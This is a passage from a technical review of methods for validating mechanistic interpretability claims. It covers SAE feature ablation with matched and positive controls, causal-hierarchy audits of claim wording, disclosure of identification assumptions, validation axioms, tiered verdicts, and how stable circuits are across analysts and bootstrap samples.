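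For the consequence test, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE, 600 in all, and removed each feature's contribution from the activations. This subtraction leaves in place whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that replacing the activations with an edited reconstruction would also remove that unreconstructed part, mixing its effect with the feature's.

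The researchers then measured the change in loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. For a feature f with concept C, the statistic is

S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE[ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C],

where ΔL_C is the average rise in loss at positions where C comes next, ΔL_¬C is the average rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. If removing the weekday feature raised the loss by 0.30 before weekday names and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S_f would be 2.8. A feature counts as supported if S_f is above 1.96 and ΔL_C is positive. The second condition excludes features whose removal improves predictions of C but improves other predictions even more.

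Removing any active feature disturbs the model, so the researchers compared each selected feature with three matched controls from the same SAE. The controls had similar firing rates and activation sizes but represented different concepts, and the researchers tested them on the selected feature's concept. Matching for size matters because undersized control edits weakened Eftekharizadeh's one passing result, and oversized ones elsewhere in the same study could have hidden a specific effect. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes a related standard for circuits, under which an intervention should fail on matched negative examples, avoid unrelated damage and do better than simple alternatives.

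Of the 600 features, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the last part of the text, and 4 had no suitable control. Ablation supported 183 of the remaining 405 features (45 per cent) and 2 of the 405 matched controls (0.5 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points.

Enrichment is informative, since features with the same activity but a different concept almost never passed, but it is far from sufficient. Even among the ten most enriched features of each SAE, ablation supported only 55%. The rate could be lower for an ordinary accepted feature, because the tested features were the top 600 of the 4,490 that cleared the threshold.

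Excluding the 191 untestable features also affects the result, since counting them as failures lowers it from 0.45 to 0.31. That would be harsh, however, because 118 of them shared a single concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article in the second part of the text and never in the third. The untestable features were about as enriched as the others (a median of 52.6 against 55.4), so excluding them probably did not favour strong candidates. Because many features can share one concept, as the "Townsend" features do, the confidence interval treats features that share a concept as a cluster rather than as independent results.

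The researchers changed their analysis after seeing a first result. In a written plan committed on 1 September 2026, they had named the difference between features and controls as the main outcome and promised to withdraw the claim if its interval included zero. In the first run, with one control per feature, 0.46 of features and 0.07 of controls were supported. They then introduced the three-way split, changed the definition of a concept, replaced the ablation method and the standard error, added the extra controls, and dropped the untestable features. The share of supported features hardly changed, but the controls' rate fell from 0.07 to 0.005. Part of that fall comes from a rule that counts the controls as supported only if most of the three pass. With one control per feature, the rate under the new analysis is 0.02. The main finding holds either way, but the near-zero rate for controls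 is partly due to choices made after the first result.

### Positive controls for the ablation test

Ablation failed to support the claims about 222 of the 405 features. Either those features lacked the claimed effect or the test missed it. To find out how often the test misses real effects, the researchers ran a positive control for each concept, ablating the gradient direction that most raises the score of the concept's token. Ablating that direction should harm predictions of the concept more than other predictions.

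| Setting | SAE features supported | Matched controls supported | Gradient directions supported | Gradient directions with the wrong relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The controls worked on the two Pythia-160M settings, where the test detected 90% of the gradient directions, but they failed on Pythia-410M. At layer 8, removing the direction usually harmed the concept less than it harmed everything else. One possible reason is that a gradient measures the effect of adding to the activations along a direction, whereas ablation removes their existing component along it. If that component is negative, removing it makes the concept more likely.

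The positive control failed on Pythia-410M, so nobody knows how many effects the test missed there. The failure doesn't show that the test can't detect effects, and ablation still supported about half of the SAE features. The interpretable results are those for Pythia-160M, where the share of features that ablation supported was 0.40 for enriched features and 0.000 for their controls. If the test detects 0.90 of real effects, the true share for enriched features would be about 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, so missed effects would account for few of the unsupported features. This estimate assumes that the effects of SAE features are as easy to detect as those of directions chosen for their influence on the concept. The 0.90 may also be too high, because the researchers used the same score to decide which settings had valid controls and to measure detection in them.

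In a second intervention, activation, the researchers added each feature where it was inactive, rather than removing it where it was active (ablation), and checked whether the concept became easier to predict. Activation supported 262 of the 405 features (65%), including 162 of the 183 that ablation had supported and 100 of the 222 that it had not. At least one intervention supported 283 features (70%), and neither supported the other 122. Activation was not part of the original plan and had no matched controls, so some of the additional features may have passed because of general disturbance. The study also tested only concepts that were single next tokens, in models with at most 410 million parameters.

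### When ablation finds no effect

Removing a feature can do a lot of damage even when its S_f is near zero, because the feature may help with every prediction equally or matter for a token other than its label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored Gemma-2 features on how closely their activating tokens matched the tokens their weights promote, and on how much amplifying the features raised those tokens in the model's predictions. Few features scored high on both. Many in the middle layers scored low on both, and these may do intermediate work that neither score captures.

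Redundancy can also hide a feature that the model uses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined SAE features in GPT-2 that fired for particular names, in a task that required the model to work out who received an object. Removing 15 of them together reduced accuracy from 100 to 98.4 per cent. The average margin between the right and wrong names fell by more, from 3.71 to 3.33. The features contributed, but other pathways could do the job without them. Accuracy alone would have hidden most of the effect, because the margin could shrink a lot before the model made an error. This is why a continuous measure with room to change is among the requirements in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), along with matched controls on fresh data and a check that the ablation code removes what it should. The requirements apply to both null and positive results.

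Other components may also respond to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied models judging whether statements were true, and traced more than half of the verdict in each of four models to one or two neurons. Many later components already counteracted those neurons during normal operation, and when the researchers weakened the neurons' signal, this opposition weakened in proportion. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal instead. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers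 had picked components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. On this account, ablation measures a component's contribution minus the opposition it triggers, so a component with a large direct effect can look minor.

The same work shows that setting an activation to zero is not a fixed amount of removal. Let a neuron's activation be a on a true statement and a′ on its false twin, with midpoint m. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value v on the scale

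λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps one for the other. If the two activations are 1 and −1, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 0, as intended. If they are 6 and 4, the midpoint is 5 and zero gives λ = 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5. That goes far beyond the value for a false statement, into a range the neuron might never normally reach.

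The result can also depend on which SAE the feature came from. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features tied to single words in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, removing these features lowered the word's score more than removing controls of similar activation size. This extends the Pythia finding to larger models, although it compares groups of features rather than testing each one. On Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with one family of SAEs but in only 9 of 26 with another. Because the network was the same, a failed test in the second family is weak evidence about what the network uses. An SAE may, for example, split one signal among several features, so removing one leaves the rest.

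Ablating a feature that doesn't fire has no effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model in which some pairs of concepts shared one axis, pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned a single feature for each shared axis, which fired for only one of the two concepts, so ablating it did nothing to the other. Pushing the feature in the negative direction raised that other concept's output by 143 to 310 times the average change in the rest, across five such pairs. Removing a feature and adding it can therefore give opposite results, though this can't account for the 222 Pythia features, which the researchers had selected because they fired before their concepts.

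Averaging can also hide effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's outputs changed. Few features changed the outputs in one consistent direction. Features associated with copying or following a rule in the prompt were especially variable, probably because the right output depends on what the prompt supplies. For example, a feature that helps copy an earlier word might matter for "Tuesday" in one prompt and "enlarged" in another. A test that labeled this feature "Tuesday" and averaged its effect over every occurrence of that word could easily find no effect.

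## Matching the wording of a claim to its causal evidence

Showing that removing the weekday feature harms weekday predictions does not establish that "this feature encodes weekdays" or that "this is the weekday mechanism." Several recent papers propose limiting such claims to what the method can identify. A method identifies an answer only if its evidence rules out the alternatives, so evidence that is merely consistent with the answer is not enough.

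### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard using a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level. The paper's running example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests.

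| Level | General question | Question about refusal | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A vary with B? | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | Probing, listing the texts that activate a feature |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would B have been different if A had been? | For a harmful prompt that the model answered, what change in activations would have made it refuse? | Few current methods |

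A probe provides evidence only of association because the researcher observes the network without intervening on it. Even if the probe predicts refusal accurately, an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal.

Ablation and patching are interventions because the experimenter sets the activation. They measure an average effect over the tested prompts for one choice of replacement value. Steering is also an intervention, in which the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way, for example towards refusal. Success shows that the direction gives some control over behaviour. The claim that the model itself uses this direction to represent refusal also requires assuming that the direction doesn't mix several concepts or act through a shortcut that the model never uses on its own.

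Interventions and counterfactuals are harder to tell apart. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if layer 5 had had the activations it produces for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's procedure, the researcher infers the hidden factors behind the original run, changes the activations, and predicts the output with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching only changes the activations and lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps.

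For raw activations, this seems too strict. Once the prompt and weights are fixed, the network's forward pass has no hidden factors, so rerunning it with a different activation gives exactly the output that would have followed. The objection is stronger when the claim concerns a concept, such as what the model would have written had it "believed" the tower was in Rome, because someone must first establish which activations correspond to that belief. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching amounts to a counterfactual. Before their paper, *What's your Use Case?* had already used the causal hierarchy to divide interpretability into claims that need different tests.

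### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 to find out how often papers claim more than their methods support. An annotator gave each claim two scores from 1 (association) to 3 (counterfactual), one for the method and one for the wording. The claim's gap was the wording score minus the method score, or zero if the method scored higher.

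The wording score depended mostly on verbs. "Correlates with" scored 1, "mediates" scored 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" scored 3. A probing result reported as "the model encodes X" therefore had a gap of 2.

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap (53.5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63). The gap was one level for 76 of these, typically because the paper called a patching result "the circuit", and two levels for the other 23. Lack of space doesn't explain the pattern, since the rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent).

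These figures describe wording and don't show that the findings are wrong. The audit scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". It also gave no credit for acknowledging other possible circuits later in a paper if the abstract referred to "the circuit". One of the papers with a gap described an algorithm that several groups have since replicated. When Joshi and colleagues excused the 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47 per cent.

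The annotators are a bigger problem. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, was the main annotator, under human oversight. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rescored all the claims using a shared codebook. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below the minimum of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims scored as having a gap ranged from 34 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 66 per cent for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42 per cent of claims with a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5 per cent in the original session. Even close agreement would have been weak evidence, because all these models were trained on the same interpretability literature and may reproduce its habits.

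The paper also treats its most important verb, "encodes", inconsistently. Its codebook classifies the verb as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who followed the checklist could report a probing result in words that the audit would score as a two-level gap. The audit is good evidence that strong wording is common, but the exact rate depends heavily on who interprets the verbs and how.

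### Disclosing identification assumptions

A researcher can correctly describe an ablation as causal without knowing why the output changed. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow a norm from econometrics, where authors state the assumptions under which their data would reveal a causal effect. They argue that interpretability papers often report a good score on some metric instead of stating those assumptions. The table gives their four main examples.

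| Method | Usual metric | Assumptions left untested | Why a score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output after the patch | The circuit includes every relevant pathway, and the patch activates no dormant one | The effect may travel through a parallel or dormant pathway |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Change in behaviour | The SAE has found the network's own basic units | A feature can affect behaviour without being a basic unit |
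| Causal abstraction | Alignment between activations and an algorithm's variables | The search found a real correspondence | The optimiser may have learned a spurious one |
| Probing followed by ablation | Damage after the ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace, and ablation removes all of it | Finding no damage may only mean that the concept is spread out |

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers chosen to cover the main methods. A single coder rated the papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, but three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a metric as causal support without separating the two, three did so with caveats, and the remaining two, both critiques of existing methods, kept them separate.

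When Lin and Liu extended their analysis to 30 papers with two coders, they again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. However, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The result of zero out of 30 therefore adds little to the earlier zero out of ten. The coders also agreed poorly about disclosure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule or the lack of full texts could equally explain it.

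Their proposed remedy doesn't depend on these counts. A paper would state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that identifies the cause. Its main text would number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. For every core assumption, it would report a test, show how the conclusion changes if the assumption is false, or state what finding would count against it. It would also discuss what remains of the claim if the assumptions fail. For the weekday feature, one assumption would be that ablation removes the whole weekday signal. Finding a second feature that carries the same signal would count against it.

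One objection is that interpretability is engineering, so a method that works needs no causal theory. Lin and Liu reply that the requirement applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary. This exempts fewer papers than it seems to, because Lin and Liu count "circuit" as causal vocabulary, and an engineer may use the word just to name a set of components.

Another objection is that the field is too young for formal disclosure. Lin and Liu reply that authors need not adopt a particular causal framework, only state what their interventions already assume. This is convincing for assumptions the authors know they are making, but it helps less with those nobody has noticed yet. Several of the assumptions in the table became prominent only after later work exposed a failure. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that disclosure could become boilerplate, and they would rely on reviewers to tell serious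 statements from empty ones.

### From causal role to organisation

After stating the assumptions, the researcher still has to choose the next experiment. Hu and colleagues set out an order for these experiments. The early steps are to distinguish represented information from used information, and causal relevance from causal role. The next step is to examine organisation, meaning how the roles depend on one another.

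In the weekday example, one component might carry the starting day, another the number of days to add, and a third the answer. Knowing all three roles doesn't show that the third component gets its information from the other two. It might get that information from the original text by another route.

Hu and colleagues illustrate how to settle such questions with an experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. Briefly silencing one half disturbed its activity, which then quickly recovered. When the experimenters silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The two results suggest, together but not separately, that either half can sustain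 the activity and that a connection between them lets one restore the other.

A second example shows why a large effect can mislead about a component's role. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. Sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Ablation in a trained network resembles sudden silencing because the remaining weights do not adapt.

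Hu and colleagues add that the choice of measurement affects every inference, and that the unit of explanation is a hypothesis. They advise researchers who find a selective neuron to check whether the wider population still performs the computation without it, look for what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, reconsider the choice of unit. They support these steps with past studies from neuroscience and interpretability, but have not tested whether researchers who follow them reach better conclusions.

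### Checking every step of an explanation

An explanation that gives every part a role and connects the parts amounts to a program, which a researcher can compare with the network one step at a time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into four axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. Their approach requires a map α that translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a map γ that translates symbols back into activations.

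The axiom of component equivalence checks one step on its own. Let tᵢ(x) be the network's activations after its first i components, and let hᵢ be step i of the program. The axiom requires

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(tᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε,

so the program's step, given what the network held before, must produce what the network holds afterwards, on all but a share ε of inputs. Component replaceability puts the step's result back into the network through γ and requires the final output to stay the same. The two prefix axioms make the same comparisons after running the program from the beginning up to that step. They are needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as half.

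Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. Given 50 and 80, it should answer 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. According to an earlier study, the network represents each number n as cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113, for five values of k. It then combines them using identities such as

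cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and chooses the answer c for which the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies is largest.

To check the combining step for k = 14, α first reads the sines and cosines of 50w and 80w from the early activations. The program combines them to get cos(130w), about 0.79. Suppose a second α then reads the corresponding value from the later activations as 0.74. Whether the two values match depends on the required precision. If both are rounded to one decimal place, they become 0.8 and 0.7, so the step fails.

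With this kind of rounding, Palumbo and colleagues found an ε of 1, the worst possible value. They also tried a looser rule, under which two values match if they have the same effect on everything that follows, in the program and in the network. If 0.74 and 0.79 both lead to 17, the step passes. Under this rule, ε was 0.000335, which is the upper end of a confidence interval and corresponds to about 8,900 sums without a mismatch.

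The results strongly support the claim that the network's answers behave as if it combined the angles this way, but the claim that its activations hold these values to one decimal place is false. The looser rule also makes the axiom a weaker test of what happens inside the network, because it ignores every difference that has no later effect, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge. The maps here were linear, which matters because theoretical work on causal abstraction suggests that very flexible maps can make almost any match possible.

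A network's interior and output are worth checking separately, because checking outputs alone can favour the description that fits the neurons worse. This happened with a second network, which judged whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables could be true. Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of 34 neurons in its final block. The simpler description gave the wrong pattern of active neurons on up to 31 per cent of formulas, against 18 per cent for the more complex one. Yet when they substituted the descriptions into the network, the simpler one changed the final answer on at most 0.3 per cent of formulas and the complex one on 1.3 per cent.

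### Turning several criteria into a verdict

A claim may do well on some of these standards and badly on others, so someone has to combine the results. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts a mechanistic explanation as valid only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain and makes testable predictions. Barez and colleagues instead give separate metrics for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

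*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits with guidelines that the research community would keep revising. It illustrates a patching audit with an invented model that labels patients' symptom descriptions as urgent or not. The auditors fix the model version and data, inspect the altered prompts, reproduce the study's main results, and find no fault. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of "urgent". They recalculate using the logit difference, which is the raw score for "urgent" minus the raw score for "non urgent", and find that several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one.

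Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "urgent", 1 for "non urgent" and 2 for an irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is then 42 per cent. If a patch lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, that probability rises to 67 per cent, although "urgent" still scores only 1 point higher than "non urgent". In the invented audit, this fault overturns the study's central claim despite the checks the study passed.

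Lan and colleagues also built a simple automated audit for claims about minimal circuits, in which a language model checks a written explanation for evidence on ten points. A toy explanation of the indirect-object task passed eight, including evidence that the circuit was necessary and sufficient. It failed the other two because it reported only one random seed and did not explore what happened when two components were equally good candidates for removal. The audit checks only the text and runs no experiments. The published indirect-object circuit failed all three ideal tests that Shi and colleagues ran on it, so a high audit score could be badly misleading about the circuit itself. The audit also has no rule for interpreting a score such as eight out of ten.

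The online framework in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* replaces such counts with five tiers. To reach a tier, a claim must meet all the requirements of that tier and of every tier below it.

| Tier | Main evidence added | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim with a measurement | An SAE feature that appears to represent nouns |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more damage than removing random components of the same size | The indirect-object circuit as first evaluated |
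| Mechanistically supported | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, and ablating it mostly spares other behaviours | The greater-than circuit |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or model sizes | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated within scope | Every component has a known function, and a new quantitative prediction has come true | The modular-addition network |

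The weakest essential kind of evidence sets a claim's tier. A claim with excellent ablation results but an unreliable measurement stays at "proposed", whereas a ten-point scorecard might give it nine. The verdicts "underdetermined", used when rival explanations fit equally well, and "disconfirmed" are outside the tiers. Each verdict includes the claim's scope and the next experiment it needs, which is more informative than a total score. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* recommends one of the two tiers above "proposed" as the default for circuits found in a single model on a single task.

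Assigning claims to tiers still takes much judgement, as the examples show. The greater-than circuit is in a tier that requires it to reproduce the behaviour alone, but it failed Shi and colleagues' test of whether it does so as well as the full model. It can meet the requirement only with a looser tolerance. The modular-addition network is in the top tier, yet its activations did not match the published algorithm under simple rounding. Mechanistic Validity's own pages also differ on the minimum evidence for "causally suggestive". *Verdict Anatomy* lists only damage from ablation, while the fuller description also requires a comparison with random components.

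### Whether checklists improve judgements

There is little direct evidence that any of these schemes helps people reject false claims or accept true ones. The closest comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which describes an automated evaluator that applies explicit checks and runs a study's code. On 30 pieces of interpretability research by humans and AI agents, its results agreed with those of human experts, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that systematic checking catches real errors, but the results can't be attributed to the checklist alone, because the evaluator also had the output from running the code.

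The two audits of published papers are less encouraging. Annotators who shared a codebook or rubric still often disagreed, so some of their judgements must be wrong, and even those they agreed on could be.

Lan and colleagues point to reporting and grading standards in biology and medicine as precedents, but these show only that such standards are workable. They have not yet tested their own reviewing platform, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A direct test would give reviewers claims that the organisers already know to be true or false, let half the reviewers use the checklist, and compare the two groups' mistakes. Mahale (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity* that defensible choices of settings can lead analysts to different circuits for the same behaviour. Even a checklist that did well in the test would not remove such disagreements, because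 they arise before the review begins.

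## Stability across analysts and rival explanations

Suppose two researchers study how the same model handles weekdays, both using published methods. One sets ablated activations to zero and traces the behaviour to early layers, while the other replaces them with averages and traces it to late layers. A checklist audit of either paper alone wouldn't reveal the conflict. Some researchers therefore ask that a mechanistic claim hold up under reasonable changes of method, data and random seed. They also ask that it outperform rival explanations, because a good fit is weak evidence if many incompatible explanations fit equally well.

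### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale tested the first standard with a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which a researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports the spread of results. The motive was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is poor evidence of how a system works if a second analyst with the same model and tools would document an incompatible one.

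The study used GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in which the model reads text such as "Ann and Tom went out. Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Ann". It varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. For each choice, the last column of the table gives the rate of disagreement that remains if all analysts make that choice the same way.

| Choice | Options | Remaining disagreement |
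|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces an ablated activation | 7 | 70.1% |
| How the search scores connections | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to corrupt the prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompt | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the seven ablation methods ignore the corrupted prompt, which leaves 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. The total is 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. The preregistered plan included a seventh way of scoring connections, which crashed on every run.

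No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications, leaving 7,561. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a claim with two parts: whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale measured disagreement as

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of specifications that produced claim c and N is 7,561. F is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different claims. It was 73.2 per cent, out of a maximum of about 89 per cent for nine possible claims.

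Under the proposed acceptance criterion, the most common claim should cover at least 80 per cent of specifications, or 95 per cent in the strictest version. The most common claim here was "early layers, distributed", which covered 41.1 per cent, followed by "late layers, sparse" at 28.5 per cent.

Standardising the metric reduced disagreement most, but no single choice came close to removing it. Disagreement is also hard to trace to its sources in studies that give many analysts the same data. In one, by Breznau and colleagues (2022), the identified differences between analyses explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation in results, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026). *ForkSCOPE* also reports the criticism that most multiverse studies don't justify the alternatives they include. Mahale's options all have precedents, but the grid combines them freely, so it may contain combinations that no competent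 analyst would choose.

### How circuit size and wording affect the result

The circuits behind these claims had little in common. Mahale compared them using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges (connections) that two circuits share by the number found in either. Two ten-edge circuits with five edges in common score 5/15, or 0.33. The median pair scored 0.04, and only 1 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8.

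Differences in circuit size limit this score, however. The accepted circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and those two extremes were the most common sizes. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up 18 per cent of the total, and they score at most 0.001, even when the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger. The 4 per cent median therefore partly reflects disagreement about how large a circuit should be.

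Circuit size also affects the written claims. Nearly all the "early layers, distributed" claims must have come from circuits with at least 5,000 edges, while the "late layers, sparse" claims describe small circuits. Mahale treats the two descriptions as contradictory, but both could be true if the few strongest connections are in late layers and the many weaker ones are mostly in early layers.

Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate was 27.5 per cent, or 27.1 per cent if the claim named only the layers. The average is this low because all circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim. The rate was between 34 and 58 per cent at each smaller size, and about 45 per cent across those sizes combined. Large circuits explain little, since 10,000 edges is almost a third of the model, and claims from circuits small enough for a person to understand conflict nearly half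 the time.

Comparing circuits of the same size also reverses the comparison with random circuits. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than random circuits of matching sizes (73.2 against 67.7 per cent), because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component in the model and so all produce the same claim. Within a single size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often (27.5 against 42.3 per cent), which shows that the search finds something random selection doesn't. Most of these same-size pairs are of 10-edge circuits, for which the rates were 45 per cent for discovered circuits and 73 per cent for random ones.

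The rules for turning circuits into claims might also have inflated the disagreement. Nine other ways of dividing circuits into size classes gave rates between 70 and 77 per cent, so the exact boundaries matter little. Removing size from the claim lowered the rate to 57.3 per cent. Even the simplest statement, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5 per cent of pairs, out of a possible maximum of about 50 per cent. Including size therefore raises the headline figure considerably, but much of the disagreement remains without it.

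Circuits with different edges could still behave alike, so Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but this was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015), so on this evidence the circuits are not interchangeable.

The smallest circuits in that study were right on about 51 per cent of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve, and we would not expect guesses from two different circuits to agree. These circuits could still enter the study because one of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, measures the effect of removing a circuit and doesn't require the circuit to do the task alone. Comprehensiveness rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates and accounted for over half of the accepted circuits. The study is therefore strong evidence that current acceptance rules admit conflicting claims, but weaker evidence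 that good explanations conflict. It also covers only one model and one task, and Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but not yet run it.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Smaller changes than Mahale's can also alter a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied a popular family of search methods that use gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. The approximated effects varied more, often by more than their average size.

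This noise also affects circuit searches. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples (datasets drawn with replacement from the original examples) for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new datasets from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

Settings mattered even more in some cases. On the greater-than task, two versions of one method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so faithfulness was no basis for choosing between them. The circuits found in the same Llama model for the indirect-object task were also nearly disjoint, but they gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, so their instability is less surprising.

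Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. A study of a copying task shows that whether this standard is sensible depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for continuing repeated sequences from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were and running three searches for each condition. Even for tokens of similar frequency, the average overlap between searches ranged from 0.39 to 0.79 across models, so no model's average would have met a threshold of 0.8.

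The differences in edges had almost no effect on behaviour. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three searches on tokens of similar frequency. Yet circuits did about as well on test data from another search as on data from their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Adding edges found in only one condition to those common to all five helped performance in the other conditions almost as much as in that one.

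A positive control makes this result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that different components handled copying and recall, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could therefore have found separate mechanisms of similar size in the Pythia models.

Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. This is weaker support than it seems, because two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent by chance. The evidence from swapping datasets and edges doesn't have this problem.

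Differences in search method and circuit performance probably explain the apparent conflict with Mahale. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method fixed, and its circuits for the four larger models all recovered at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and accepted circuits that could barely do the task. Requiring every circuit to perform well before testing stability would show how much disagreement remains.

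### Rival explanations that fit perfectly

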